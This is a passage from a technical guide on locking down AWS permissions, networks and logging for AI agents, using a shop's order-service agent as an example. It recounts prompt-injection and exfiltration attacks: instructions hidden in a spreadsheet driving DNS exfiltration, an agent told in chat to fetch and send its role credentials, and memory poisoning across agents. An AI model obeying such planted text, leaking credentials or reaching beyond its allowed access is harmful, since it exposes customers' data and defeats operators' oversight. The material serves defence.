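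If the agent needs a few outside sites, the customer can send its traffic through a firewall with an outbound allowlist. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes how to do this with AWS Network Firewall. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it normally sends the site's name before the encryption starts. The firewall reads the name, lets the connection continue if the name is on the list, and drops it otherwise. An agent that follows the note in the log still can't connect to the attacker's site by name.

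However, the firewall relies on the announced name, and AWS warns that traffic with manipulated headers could get past it. The firewall also cannot inspect encrypted traffic unless the AWS customer sets up decryption, so it would otherwise miss customer records sent to a permitted site.

Broad entries in the list can also let data out. AWS's sample list includes `.amazonaws.com`, which covers AWS's own services but also public buckets and other endpoints that any AWS customer, including an attacker, can create. AWS points this out and recommends private connections to its services instead. AWS's *Network architecture*, which documents a sample agent project, lists a broad GitHub entry as a possible exfiltration route because it includes pages that GitHub users publish.

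### Name lookups

A program that can't connect to an outside site may still be able to look up the site's address through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. If the answer isn't already cached, the query goes to a server that the domain's owner controls, so the owner can see which names under the domain are being looked up. Code can therefore send the owner a fragment of a customer record by looking up a name that begins with it, even if every later connection fails, and the reply can carry instructions back.

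AWS originally described Code Interpreter's Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust, a security company, found that it still allowed DNS lookups of outside names. In a demonstration, its researchers hid instructions in the kind of spreadsheet file people give a chatbot to analyse. These led the interpreter to run code that checked for commands through DNS. The researchers then used DNS to list the account's storage buckets and copy out three files of invented customer details, payment keys and quarterly revenue.

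According to BeyondTrust, the theft depended on the interpreter's role having permission to read those files. Least privilege would have narrowed that permission. If the role had been limited to crash reports, the same hole in the sandbox would have leaked only those.

AWS's response changed several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the problem, and AWS reproduced it three days later |
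| 1 November 2025 | AWS put a fix into production |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the fix and was working on a sturdier one |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decided to change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closed the channel |

AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It explained that sandbox mode needed DNS to reach S3, and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode. However, AWS gave the finding a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. BeyondTrust says data can no longer be exfiltrated this way.

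Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same channel to AWS in November 2025 after sending a test string out of the sandbox in a lookup. It observed that people who trust the word "sandbox" often give these interpreters powerful roles that they would never give an interpreter in Public mode. In *Resource management*, AWS now promises only "limited external network access" in Sandbox mode.

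After the fix, Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, ran the same checks in each mode on 26 April:

| Mode | Could code look up outside names? | Where could it connect? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Anywhere |
| Sandbox | No | S3 only |
| VPC without an internet route | Yes | Private connections to AWS services |
| The same VPC with a DNS allowlist | No | Private connections to AWS services |

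The resolver that AWS supplies to every VPC looks up any domain name, even if the network has no route to the internet. Customers who moved to VPC mode on AWS's advice could therefore still have the leak they were trying to avoid, although Gebala had expected this mode to be the most restrictive. Adding Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS service that refuses lookups of names outside a list, closed the leak. Unit 42 reports that AWS recommended this service for VPC mode.

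The evidence is one practitioner's test in one region, and Gebala didn't set up a hostile DNS server to receive data. Since BeyondTrust had already shown what such a server can do with working lookups, the missing step is small. (Gebala also believes that AWS had tightened Sandbox mode before Unit 42 published on 7 April. BeyondTrust's timeline puts the fix on 15 April, and a test on 26 April fits either date.)

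The network firewall and the DNS firewall each cover traffic that the other misses. According to AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration*, DNS lookups through the VPC's resolver bypass the network firewall. The DNS firewall inspects only lookups, so it doesn't catch code that connects directly to an IP address.

AWS accepts that last gap in its sample project, considering it tolerable for a "confused agent", which uses ordinary site names, but not for a sophisticated adversary. This distinction is less reliable for the order-service agent, because a confused agent may be following text that an adversary wrote, and that text can include a numerical address.

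The project makes three other compromises. All agent sessions in the network share one allowlist, so a site that one task needs becomes available to every other task. The DNS firewall starts in an observation mode that records forbidden lookups without blocking them. If the firewall service fails, lookups go through, which AWS chose so that a fault wouldn't end sessions that can last eight hours.

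Cost explains some of these choices. AWS estimates that the project's network and web protection costs $145 to $150 a month, including less than a dollar for DNS Firewall. Network Firewall would add about $274 a month for each endpoint. The order-service agent may not need it. If the shop drops the status-page check, the agent can run in a VPC with no internet route, where direct connections to outside addresses fail anyway.

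### AWS itself as a way out

An agent on a closed network still has to reach AWS, and an attacker can have an AWS account. If the agent copies an export to a bucket in that account, the traffic stays within AWS.

A role without write permission prevents the simplest version of this. It doesn't help if injected code supplies credentials for the attacker's own account, because AWS then checks the attacker's permissions instead of the agent's. Blocking that requires a separate network rule.

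A VPC endpoint is a private connection from a customer's network to one AWS service, and a policy can limit which requests pass through it. AWS publishes an example policy for S3 that denies every operation unless the bucket belongs to the customer's organisation. The policy applies to whoever sends the request, so borrowed credentials don't get around it. The shop could also allow only named buckets. AWS's setup instructions for AgentCore include a policy that allows reads only from the bucket where AWS keeps the agent's program. The shop would add the folder of crash reports to that policy.

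AWS calls the wider scheme a data perimeter. Its aim, in AWS's *Perimeter implementation*, is that only trusted identities reach trusted resources, and only from expected networks. The same guide is candid about the exceptions:

- A VPC endpoint handles requests to its own region (AWS groups its data centres by region). A request to a bucket in another region doesn't pass through the endpoint, so the endpoint's policy doesn't apply. On a network without an internet route it should simply fail.
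- Some companies let anyone on the network download public files from S3 without credentials. A request for a file contains the file's name, which can hold data in the same way as a web address.
- Some AWS services write to buckets on a caller's behalf. Athena, which runs queries on stored files, can write its results to a bucket that belongs to anybody.
- A user can share a disk snapshot with an outside account, or set a log group to forward its lines there. The snapshot and the log group belong to the organisation, so a rule about who owns the resource doesn't catch this.

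Sharing a snapshot or redirecting a log group requires permission to change settings, so a read-only policy prevents exfiltration by either route.

Sandbox mode calls for caution for the same reason. Gebala found that it can still reach S3, and suggests that an attacker might copy data to an outside bucket if the interpreter's role allows writing there. Gebala recommends a narrow role but didn't test the theft. A narrow role wouldn't prevent it if the code carried the attacker's credentials, whereas a VPC endpoint policy would block the outside bucket whichever credentials the code used.

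### What CloudTrail records

If the theft succeeds anyway, the shop will want to know what the agent read. CloudTrail records management events by default and keeps the last 90 days of them available for free. Management events are operations on the resources themselves, such as creating a bucket, and include many metadata reads, such as listing buckets or describing a table.

CloudTrail treats opening a file in S3 as a data event. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* says that CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default and never includes them in its event history. AWS's *Logging data events* puts operations on individual DynamoDB items in the same class, along with activity in AgentCore's memory and Code Interpreter. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* adds that a call to Code Interpreter can amount to using another role without leaving a record in the default log.

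After the failed-order attack, the default log would show the agent's role listing the buckets but not opening the export. If the exports had their own KMS key, the log could also show that the role had used it, because CloudTrail treats decryption with a KMS key as a management event. But AWS's *Logging management events* explains how customers can leave decryptions out because there are so many, and some will have done so.

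The shop can switch on data-event logging for selected resources, and AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends it for any bucket that holds sensitive data. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events delivered to S3, plus storage. If programs and people open files in the exports bucket 200,000 times a month, logging those reads costs 20 cents before storage. In AWS's pricing example, 300 million events a month cost $300. Cost is a reason not to log every read in a busy account, but it is a weak reason to leave out the exports, the payroll table and the second agent's memory.

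The volume of records also makes them hard to review. In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced summaries that condense data events into five-minute blocks and show how often something was accessed, for another $0.03 per 100,000 events analysed. A sudden run of reads would stand out in a summary, and the full events would then show which files the agent had opened.

Records are much easier to interpret when an agent has a narrow job. The order-service agent only has to read one folder in S3, so the shop can set an alert for any attempt by its role to open a file elsewhere. The shop can't set that alert for an agent that works across the whole account, so the theft of an export looks like routine reading.

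According to AWS, its threat-detection service, GuardDuty, has one alert for S3 reads from addresses on its lists of known threats and another for virtual servers that send data out through DNS. The first alert probably wouldn't fire for a manipulated agent, because the agent reads the export from its usual address with its own valid credentials.

CloudTrail records only requests to AWS. It can show that the role opened a customer export at 9:14, but to find out whether the contents then went to a website, the shop needs the firewall's logs, the DNS query logs and a record of the agent's tool calls. If the data left in one of the agent's answers, the shop needs a record of the conversation.

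## A separate role for each agent

An alert on the files the order-service agent opens is useful only if no other program uses the same role. Suppose the shop's second agent answers customers' questions on its website and shares the role. That agent has to look up customer records, so the role must allow it, and CloudTrail shows the role opening customer records all day. An investigator can't tell from the role's name which agent made a given request.

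Sharing a role also gives each agent the other's permissions. The order-service agent can open customer records it doesn't need, and a visitor who manipulates the website agent can reach the order service's logs and crash reports. If ten agents share one role, an attacker who takes over any of them has the permissions of all ten. The shop also can't block the role to stop one agent without stopping the other nine.

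AWS regards a dedicated role for each agent as an early step. *Agent identity and permission management*, part of AWS's Agentic AI Lens design guidance, describes five levels of maturity. At the first level, teams reuse some roles across agents and people. From the second level on, each agent has its own role, although AWS says that at the second level permissions still commonly drift away from what the job requires.

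Giving an agent its own role doesn't by itself narrow its permissions. If the shop gave each agent a separate role but attached ReadOnlyAccess to both roles, each agent could read as much as before. The shop would still gain a clearer log and a way to switch off one agent at a time.

### Who may take on the role

The role's trust policy decides which workload can use these permissions. If the order-service agent runs on AgentCore, the statement in its trust policy could look like this:

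```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Principal": { "Service": "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com" },
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceAccount": "111122223333" },
    "ArnLike": {
      "aws:SourceArn": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:runtime/order_service_agent-*"
    }
  }
}
```

`Principal` names who may take on the role, in this case the AgentCore service. `sts:AssumeRole` is the action of taking on a role, and the Security Token Service (STS) returns temporary credentials in response. The statement has no `Resource` line because a trust policy applies only to the role it belongs to.

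The two conditions guard against a confused deputy. AgentCore works for many AWS customers and uses the same service name for all of them. Without the conditions, the policy would let AgentCore use the role no matter whose agent it was starting, much as the operating system in Hardy's story let the compiler write to a file no matter who had supplied the file name. AgentCore's request for the role includes the account and the resource it is acting for. The first condition requires the shop's account number, and the second requires the order-service agent.

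The star at the end stands for the identifier that AgentCore adds to an agent's name. The role has to exist before the agent does, so the shop can't know the identifier in advance, but it can replace the star with the identifier later. If the pattern instead ended in a star right after the account number, AgentCore could take on the role for anything it runs in that account and region, including the website agent. The shop can test the condition by trying to start a different agent with the role, which should fail.

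Somebody outside AWS may also need a role in the shop's account, such as a supplier whose product analyses its logs. The usual way to stop one of the supplier's customers from getting it to open another customer's account is an external ID, a value that differs for each customer and that the supplier must send when it takes on the role. The ID may not help if an attacker takes over the supplier.

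*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attack that exploited this kind of trust. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an attacker used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data-analytics company, to take on roles that Qubole's customers had created for it, then listed resources, collected secrets and read S3 data in several customers' accounts. No AI agent was involved. The trust policies worked as written, because the requests came from the account the customers trusted. A supplier's role therefore needs permissions as narrow as an agent's, and its trust policy should name one role at the supplier instead of the supplier's whole account.

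### Four layers of identity

The execution role is only one of the identities involved when an agent acts. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, also in the Agentic AI Lens, distinguishes four:

| Layer | For the order-service agent | Limits that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Its entry in AgentCore's directory, with its own ARN | None in AWS's scheme; it says which agent this is |
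| Service identity | The execution role | Broad limits on what the agent can do at all |
| Transaction identity | The temporary credentials for one call | Limits for one operation |
| User identity | A signed token that says which engineer asked | Limits on what that person may see |

Access to the metrics, the log group and the crash-report folder belongs on the execution role, because every investigation may need them. If one investigation concerns a single day's crash reports, that limit belongs on the transaction and can be set with a session policy or session tags.

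The execution role gives the temporary worker and the on-call engineer the same access, since both reach AWS through the same agent. Distinguishing between them requires the user layer, where the agent passes along a signed token about the person and the resource checks it. If nothing checks the token, the worker gets whatever access the role allows.

Some teams let the agent take on the user's own role. AWS advises against this because the agent then has all of that person's permissions for the whole session, and the log doesn't show which of them took each action. An agent started by an alarm has no user, so its execution role has to be safe without relying on a user's permissions to limit it.

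Separate agents can also end up sharing one role unintentionally. AgentCore Gateway connects agents to tools, and each gateway runs under a single execution role. AWS says this role should cover only what the gateway's targets need. If both of the shop's agents use one gateway, its role has to cover both agents' tools. The shop then has to either restrict which tools each agent may call or set up a second gateway.

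### Agent God Mode

Many teams never write an execution role, because a setup tool creates one. AWS's AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line program, creates the runtime that hosts an agent, a memory store, a place for the agent's container image (its packaged code) and an execution role. In April 2026 Unit 42 showed what that role allowed, which it called "Agent God Mode".

The researchers deployed a test agent with the default settings and read the policy they got. It listed particular actions, but its resource lines ended in stars:

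| What the role could do | On which resources | What that opened |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write memory | `memory/*` | What every other agent in the account had stored |
| Download container images | `repository/*` | The code of other agents, and of programs that had nothing to do with agents |
| Run code in a code interpreter | `*` | Every interpreter in the account |
| Call an agent | `runtime/*` | Every other agent in the account |

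An attacker who controlled one agent still needed a memory store's identifier to open the store, and the identifier is hard to guess. The second line let the researchers download the target agent's container image, where they found the identifier in the configuration details. With it, an attacker could read the target's conversations or plant false ones.

Unit 42 thought the access to images was perhaps the most critical finding, and it is certainly the broadest, since it exposes source code across the account. For the shop's second agent, however, the memory line mattered more. Removing the image line alone would have left that agent's memory protected only by a secret identifier, and identifiers leak in other ways. If the memory line had named only the first agent's own store, an attacker with every identifier in the account still couldn't have opened any other agent's memory.

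The last two lines of the table are easier to miss in a review. A code interpreter runs under its own role, so an agent that can't read the payroll table may be able to run code in an interpreter that can. Similarly, an agent may be able to call another agent that has access the first one lacks. The first agent's policy doesn't mention payroll, so a reviewer would have to read the policy of everything the agent can call to find the problem.

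Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, reproduced the attack in June for Mitigant, a company that sells simulated attacks. Torkura set up two agents, gave one the toolkit's role and used it to attack the other. All four lines were exploitable, and the attack itself took less than a minute. Torkura points out that the interpreter route helps the attacker only if some interpreter has a stronger role than the agent's.

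In the test, CloudTrail hid the text that the attacking agent had written into the other agent's memory, even with data events turned on. The shop could prove from the logs that somebody had tampered with its agent, but it would have to look in the memory store to see the text.

AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. A developer who deploys with one command may have no reason to read that warning. Torkura reports that AWS now advises users to move to a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI.

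### AgentCorruption

In both of those tests, the attacker already controlled the agent at the start. Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, showed how an outsider could gain that control by chatting with a public agent. It published the attack on 8 October 2026 as *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), which sets out the steps and the dates.

Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine. Inside it, a metadata service provides the temporary execution-role credentials that the agent's code needs to call AWS. Zenity built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests and asked it in the chat to fetch the credentials and send them to an outside server, which it did. The attack also worked with a tool for running shell commands.

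The researchers could then use the credentials on their own computer, without the agent. Even a strict trust policy would not have stopped them, because AgentCore had assumed the role properly and the researchers had only copied the credentials it received. The role's permissions determined what they could do with those credentials.

The default role's permissions covered all AgentCore resources in the region. One permission let the researchers list the account's log groups, whose names revealed the identifiers of the other agents and their memory stores. Other permissions let them download the agents' code, call internal agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored keys for connected services.

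The researchers also wrote instructions into other agents' long-term memory to consult an attacker-controlled web page before each answer. Stolen credentials expire within hours, but these instructions can stay there until somebody finds and deletes them.

In the shop's account, a visitor to the website could have used the public agent to read the order-service agent's conversations with engineers. The permission to read stored conversations, `bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents`, made this possible. If that permission had been limited to the website agent's own memory store, the visitor could have read only that agent's conversations with other customers. That is still a serious leak, and a dedicated role can't prevent it, because an agent that remembers conversations has to be able to read them.

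AWS changed both the metadata service and the role, several months apart. These are Zenity's dates, as Cornelißen gives them:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reported that an agent could fetch its role's credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reported the broad default role |
| 14 February | AWS started all newly deployed agents with a stricter metadata service |
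| 25 February | AWS said it was working on the cause, with the role unchanged |
| 12 April | AWS closed the first report as "informative" |
| 22 June | Zenity checked again and found the role unchanged |
| 29 September | Zenity found that AWS had cut the role back substantially |
| 8 October | Zenity published |

The stricter metadata service requires a program to obtain a token with one kind of request before it asks for credentials with another. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) notes that this makes the theft much harder for an agent that can only make simple web requests. An agent that can run shell commands can probably still make both kinds of request. Eswar's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) reports that AWS warns that any code in the virtual machine can get the role's credentials.

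The change to the role did more to limit the damage. By 29 September the default role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve values from Secrets Manager. AWS made the change after 22 June, more than five months after Zenity reported the role. A team that deployed an agent before the change should still check the agent's role, because when AWS improves a setup tool, the policies the tool has already written into an account don't normally change.

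AWS does not accept that this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson called the behaviour "expected and documented", and AWS pointed out that access to another account requires explicit authorisation. It advises using least privilege and never giving an agent's role more permissions than the agent's users already have.

This answer is fair about the credentials, since a program that calls AWS has to get them from somewhere. It is less convincing about the role, because AWS chose the role's permissions itself and later removed many of them. AWS's own rule about users also counts against the old default, since a member of the public who chats with a shop's website has no right to read the conversations of the shop's internal agents.

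Spcnet.it found no reports of anyone using the attack outside Zenity's research.

### Is one role per agent practical?

A company with two agents can easily give each its own role. This is harder with thousands, and Sonrai Security's *Why AI Agents Need Least Privilege Too* says that separate identities are "rarely realistic at scale". Sonrai agrees that they would make it easier to contain damage and trace actions, but it recommends focusing instead on giving shared roles narrow permissions, short-lived credentials, and logs detailed enough to identify which agent acted.

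Sonrai has a commercial interest in this view because it sells a product that restricts permissions on existing identities. But each role does add a policy that somebody has to write, review and eventually delete, and Sonrai calculates that 92% of cloud identities already have more permissions than they need. Having a thousand neglected roles could well be worse than having twenty maintained ones.

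Companies can automate most of the work of writing these roles. They commonly create cloud resources from templates, and a template for agents can fill in the agent's name wherever the role refers to a memory store, a log group or a container image. After the first role, each new one takes no more work than the one before. The starter toolkit was also a template, though, and it put the same wildcards (*) into every role it made. A company that writes its own template should have somebody test the first role it produces by trying to read another agent's memory with it.

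Some agents can share a role. If the shop ran five copies of the order-service agent to handle a busy day, they would all do the same job with the same data, and an attacker who took over one would gain nothing by reaching the other four. The shop could tell the copies apart by giving each session its own name, which CloudTrail records next to the role. The website agent shouldn't share their role, even if it needed some of the same logs, because anyone on the internet can send it text. Torkura recommends the same kind of division for calls between agents, so that a low-trust agent can't call a high-trust one.

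A third option is to put groups of agents in separate AWS accounts. God Mode and AgentCorruption both relied on wildcards that matched everything in one account, and neither gave access to a second account. If the website agent had its own account, even the old default role would not have let it reach any other agent. The drawback is that there are more accounts to run, and any data shared between them needs an explicit grant. As Qubole's customers found, an attacker can also use those grants to get in, so a separate account works best for an agent that needs little from the others.

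For a large company, using separate accounts for public and internal agents, with a role for each kind of job in each account, would probably prevent most of the damage in these two attacks. The main disadvantage compared with one role per agent is poorer records, and Sonrai already suggests spending money on those.

### New identities for agents

None of these options deals well with sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of a job and which may exist for only a few minutes. On 1 December 2026, AWS announced IAM for agents, which is meant to give each agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS has not yet explained how these identities will relate to existing roles. If they are added on top of those roles, an agent with a broad role will be easier to identify in logs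 but as dangerous as before.

AWS describes the aim as giving each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". This limit would keep the temporary worker out of the payroll table, but it is looser than least privilege. The engineer who asks about failed orders may be an administrator, but the order-service agent needs only a small part of an administrator's permissions.

Microsoft and Google began offering identities made for agents in 2025. Azure already had managed identities for programs. One kind belongs to a single resource and is deleted with it, while the other can be shared by several resources, so companies using Azure also have to choose between separate and shared identities. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID adds an identity for each agent, which an administrator creates from a blueprint. The blueprint serves largely as a template, and a company can apply rules to all the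 agents made from it at once. But it also holds the credentials its agents use to get access tokens, so an attacker who stole those credentials could act as any of the agents. A company would therefore want separate blueprints for its public and internal agents.

On Google Cloud, programs usually run under service accounts, which several programs can share. Google's newer agent identities each belong to a single deployed agent. Google also ties the agent's access tokens to a certificate in the agent's runtime environment, so a copied token should be useless on another computer. This addresses the step in AgentCorruption where the researchers used the stolen credentials from their own machine. It wouldn't stop an attacker who kept giving the agent instructions through the chat.

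## Naming the permitted actions and resources

Somebody has to write down what an agent may do, whatever kind of identity it has. AWS recommends starting an agent's role with no permissions and adding only what each task requires. This doesn't take long for the order-service agent, because the shop knows the name of almost everything the agent needs.

### From the task to a list of calls

The agent makes five kinds of request to AWS to find out why orders stopped at 2:10, and the policy must name an action for each.

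AWS lists the actions in its Service Authorization Reference, which has a page for each service. One table on each page matches the operations a program can call with the actions that permit them. Another gives each action's access level (List, Read, Write, Tagging or Permissions management) and the types of resource to which a policy can limit it. If the table shows no resource type for an action, the policy has to use `"*"` as the resource.

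| What the agent does | Action | Access level | Narrowest resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the metrics | `cloudwatch:ListMetrics` | List | All metrics |
| Fetches their values | `cloudwatch:GetMetricData` | Read | All metrics |
| Searches the log | `logs:FilterLogEvents` | Read | One log group |
| Sees which crash reports exist | `s3:ListBucket` | List | One bucket |
| Opens a crash report | `s3:GetObject` | Read | One file |

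Even action names that seem obvious are worth looking up. According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3*, `s3:ListBucket` lists the files in one bucket, while `s3:ListAllMyBuckets` lists the buckets themselves. Even AWS's own *Using identity-based policies (IAM policies) for CloudWatch Logs* includes `s3:ListBuckets` among the permissions for its console, although the S3 reference has no such action. A policy line with a wrong name grants nothing, so the mistake may go unnoticed until an investigation fails. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer validates policies before anyone attaches them.

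The access level is only a rough guide. "Read" doesn't separate metadata from data. It covers both `s3:GetBucketVersioning`, which returns one setting, and `s3:GetObject`, which can return a customer export. It also includes `logs:StopQuery`, which cancels a search.

Sometimes two actions can do the same job, but one is easier to limit. The agent could search its logs with `logs:FilterLogEvents`, which returns the matching lines and needs no other action. That is enough for an incident that lasted a few minutes. `logs:StartQuery` can count errors by the minute, but AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon CloudWatch Logs* lists five actions that starting a query may involve, and a policy can't limit two of them to one log group.

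### Actions that accept only "all resources"

IAM allows or denies a request before the service carries it out, and it doesn't filter the results. A request for the log streams in one log group includes that group's name, which IAM can compare with the policy. A request for all the log groups in the account doesn't name any of them, so its action, `logs:DescribeLogGroups`, has no resource type. `s3:ListAllMyBuckets` has none either, so a role that calls either action gets the whole list or an error.

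A list of resource names can matter even if the role can't open any of the resources, as the log group names did in AgentCorruption. The order-service agent doesn't need to list log groups or buckets if the shop puts the names of its log group and bucket in the agent's instructions.

Metrics are harder to restrict. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch permissions reference* tells customers to use `"*"` as the resource. There is a condition called `cloudwatch:namespace`, after the named groups into which CloudWatch sorts metrics, and it looks like the obvious solution. But in AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon CloudWatch* it applies only to `PutMetricData`, which publishes metrics. A statement that required it for reading would never match, because a read request doesn't carry that value. (The same page gives the two read actions an optional resource type called a dataset, which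 appears to be for metrics in the newer OpenTelemetry format.)

The agent can therefore read every ordinary metric in the account. Metrics are numbers, so this doesn't expose customer records, but metric labels often include the names of tables and queues. If the shop publishes hourly revenue or refunds as a metric, the agent can read those figures. Leaving out `ListMetrics` wouldn't help much, because the agent could still find metrics by using search expressions in `GetMetricData`. To keep such figures from the agent, the shop would have to put them in a different account.

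### The order-service agent's policy

This is the complete policy for an investigation:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadMetrics",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["cloudwatch:ListMetrics", "cloudwatch:GetMetricData"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-west-1" }
      }
    },
    {
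      "Sid": "SearchOrderServiceLog",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "logs:FilterLogEvents",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/shop/order-service"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ListCrashReports",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-diagnostics",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "order-service/*" },
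        "Bool": { "aws:SecureTransport": "true" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OpenCrashReports",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-diagnostics/order-service/*",
      "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:SecureTransport": "true" } }
    }
  ]
}
```

`Version` is the version of the policy language. Each `Sid` is a label for human readers and has no effect on access.

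**Metrics.** The first statement has to use `"*"`, but its condition limits the agent to the region where the shop runs. It names two actions because `cloudwatch:Get*` would also allow `GetInsightRuleReport`. That action returns reports from Contributor Insights, which ranks whatever appears most often in a log. According to AWS's *Overview of managing access permissions to your CloudWatch Logs resources*, Contributor Insights doesn't check log permissions when it processes a log group. If the shop had a report ranking customers by failed payments, an agent with `cloudwatch:Get*` could read it without access to the payment logs.

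The second statement names one log group. AWS advises using this ARN form, without a suffix, for actions on a log group, and adding `:*` for actions on the streams inside it, such as `GetLogEvents`. Older policies often have the suffix everywhere, because AWS's description of `logGroupArn` mentions using the shorter form in policies only for three tagging actions. Putting a star directly after the name, without the colon, would be a mistake because it would also match a log group called `/shop/order-service-payments`.

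The statement leaves out `logs:Unmask`. CloudWatch can mask sensitive data in a log group, and only a principal with `logs:Unmask` can see the original text. Masking is the best available protection for the names and addresses in the order service's log, which the agent has to read, but it probably won't catch everything a customer types into a delivery note.

**Listing the folder.** A "folder" in S3 is just the first part of a file's name, such as `order-service/` in the crash report `order-service/crash-0210.txt`. When a program lists files, it names the bucket and can ask for only the names that begin with certain text, called the prefix. IAM checks `s3:ListBucket` against the bucket, so the policy needs a condition on the prefix to limit listing to the folder. With that condition, a request without a prefix fails, so the agent can't list the whole bucket.

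A request to open a file contains the file's full name, so the policy names the permitted folder in its resource. The prefix condition wouldn't work here because AWS doesn't provide a prefix for `GetObject` requests.

AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations* says that the resource in a policy must be of the type the action requires. A common mistake is to put both `s3:GetObject` and `s3:ListBucket` in one statement with the folder as the resource. The agent can then open crash reports but can't list them. Adding the bucket's ARN without a condition that limits listing to the folder lets the agent list every file name in the bucket.

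If the shop encrypts the crash reports with a customer-managed key, the role also needs `kms:Decrypt` on that key. AgentCore also needs permissions to host the agent, such as permission to download its container image and write its own logs. These can go in a second policy that names the agent's own resources wherever the actions allow it.

The shop should test the policy under the agent's role. The agent should be able to open a crash report but should get an error when it tries to open a customer export or list the bucket without a prefix.

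### Compared with ReadOnlyAccess

| | The shop's policy | ReadOnlyAccess |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the action list | 5 | Well over 1,000, many of which match several actions |
| Services the agent can read from | 3 | Almost all |
| Services that return stored contents | 2 (logs and S3) | At least 13 |
| Log groups | 1 | All |
| S3 | One folder of one bucket | Every bucket |
| Metrics | All, in one region | All, in every region |
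| Payroll table in DynamoDB | No | Yes |
| Second agent's memory | No | Yes |

The figure of 13 is a minimum because it includes only the services in the earlier table of data reads, from S3 and DynamoDB to AgentCore.

Some automated checks look for this difference. Cloudsplaining's *Data Exfiltration*, part of the documentation for an open-source AWS policy scanner, singles out read actions such as `s3:GetObject` when a policy doesn't limit them to particular resources. It says that unrestricted `s3:GetObject` has a long history of leaking customer data. Palo Alto Networks has a rule based on the same idea, but *Data exfiltration allowed without resource constraints misconfiguration detected in code* rates its severity "low". That rating seems too low for an agent that reads text from strangers, and a team that handles its most severe alerts first may never reach this one.

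### Access by tags

Naming resources works less well when they keep changing. If a company with 300 services wanted one agent to investigate all of them, someone would have to edit the policy every time a service was added. The list might also be too long for one policy, because AWS limits a managed policy to 6,144 characters.

Instead of listing resources, a policy can identify them by tags, which are key-value labels. In AWS's example, a policy allows access to all log groups whose `Team` tag has the value `Green`. When the Green team creates a log group with that tag, its members can use it immediately, without a policy change. Tags replace only the list of resources, so an agent's policy should still name the permitted actions. AWS's example allows `logs:*`, which also lets the team delete its log groups.

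If access depends on tags, anyone who can change a tag can change access. Adding a tag to a log group requires `logs:TagResource` or `logs:TagLogGroup`, and deployment tools and engineers who use tags to track costs commonly have these permissions. AWS's reference lists the access level of both actions as "Tagging, Write", so a reviewer who searches for "Permissions management" to find out who can widen the agent's access won't see them.

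It can also happen by accident. An engineer who sets up a payroll service by copying the order service's template may copy its tags too, and the agent can then read the payroll service's logs. An alert on policy changes won't fire, because no policy has changed.

The shop can reduce this risk by reserving one tag key for access and using the `aws:TagKeys` condition to control who may set or remove it. S3 has separate actions for tagging buckets and individual files, so the restriction has to cover those too. For an agent that needs one log group and one folder, naming them is simpler.

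### Generating a policy from usage logs

A team that starts with a broad managed policy and means to narrow it later can have Access Analyzer draft the replacement. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes what it needs:

- the role to examine
- a period of up to 90 days
- a CloudTrail trail, which stores the account's request records in a bucket
- a service role that lets Access Analyzer read those records

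The result is a template that lists the actions the role used. It often contains placeholders for resources, which somebody has to replace with real ARNs. Access Analyzer identifies individual actions only for services on a list that AWS publishes. For other services, it shows that the role used the service, and the user has to choose the actions.

Suppose the shop had given the order-service agent ReadOnlyAccess in September and used Access Analyzer to generate a policy in December. The template would omit `s3:GetObject`, although reading crash reports is one of the agent's main tasks, because opening a file is a data event and Access Analyzer doesn't identify individual actions from data events. The template would also omit `iam:PassRole`, which lets a principal hand a role to an AWS service, because CloudTrail doesn't track it. The order-service agent doesn't need `iam:PassRole`, but an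 agent that deploys software might.

The template may also contain too much, because it reflects everything the agent did, including actions its task didn't require. If the agent once looked up the payroll table's description while pursuing a wrong hypothesis, the template includes that action. AWS says the analysis also includes denied requests, so even a failed attempt could end up in the template.

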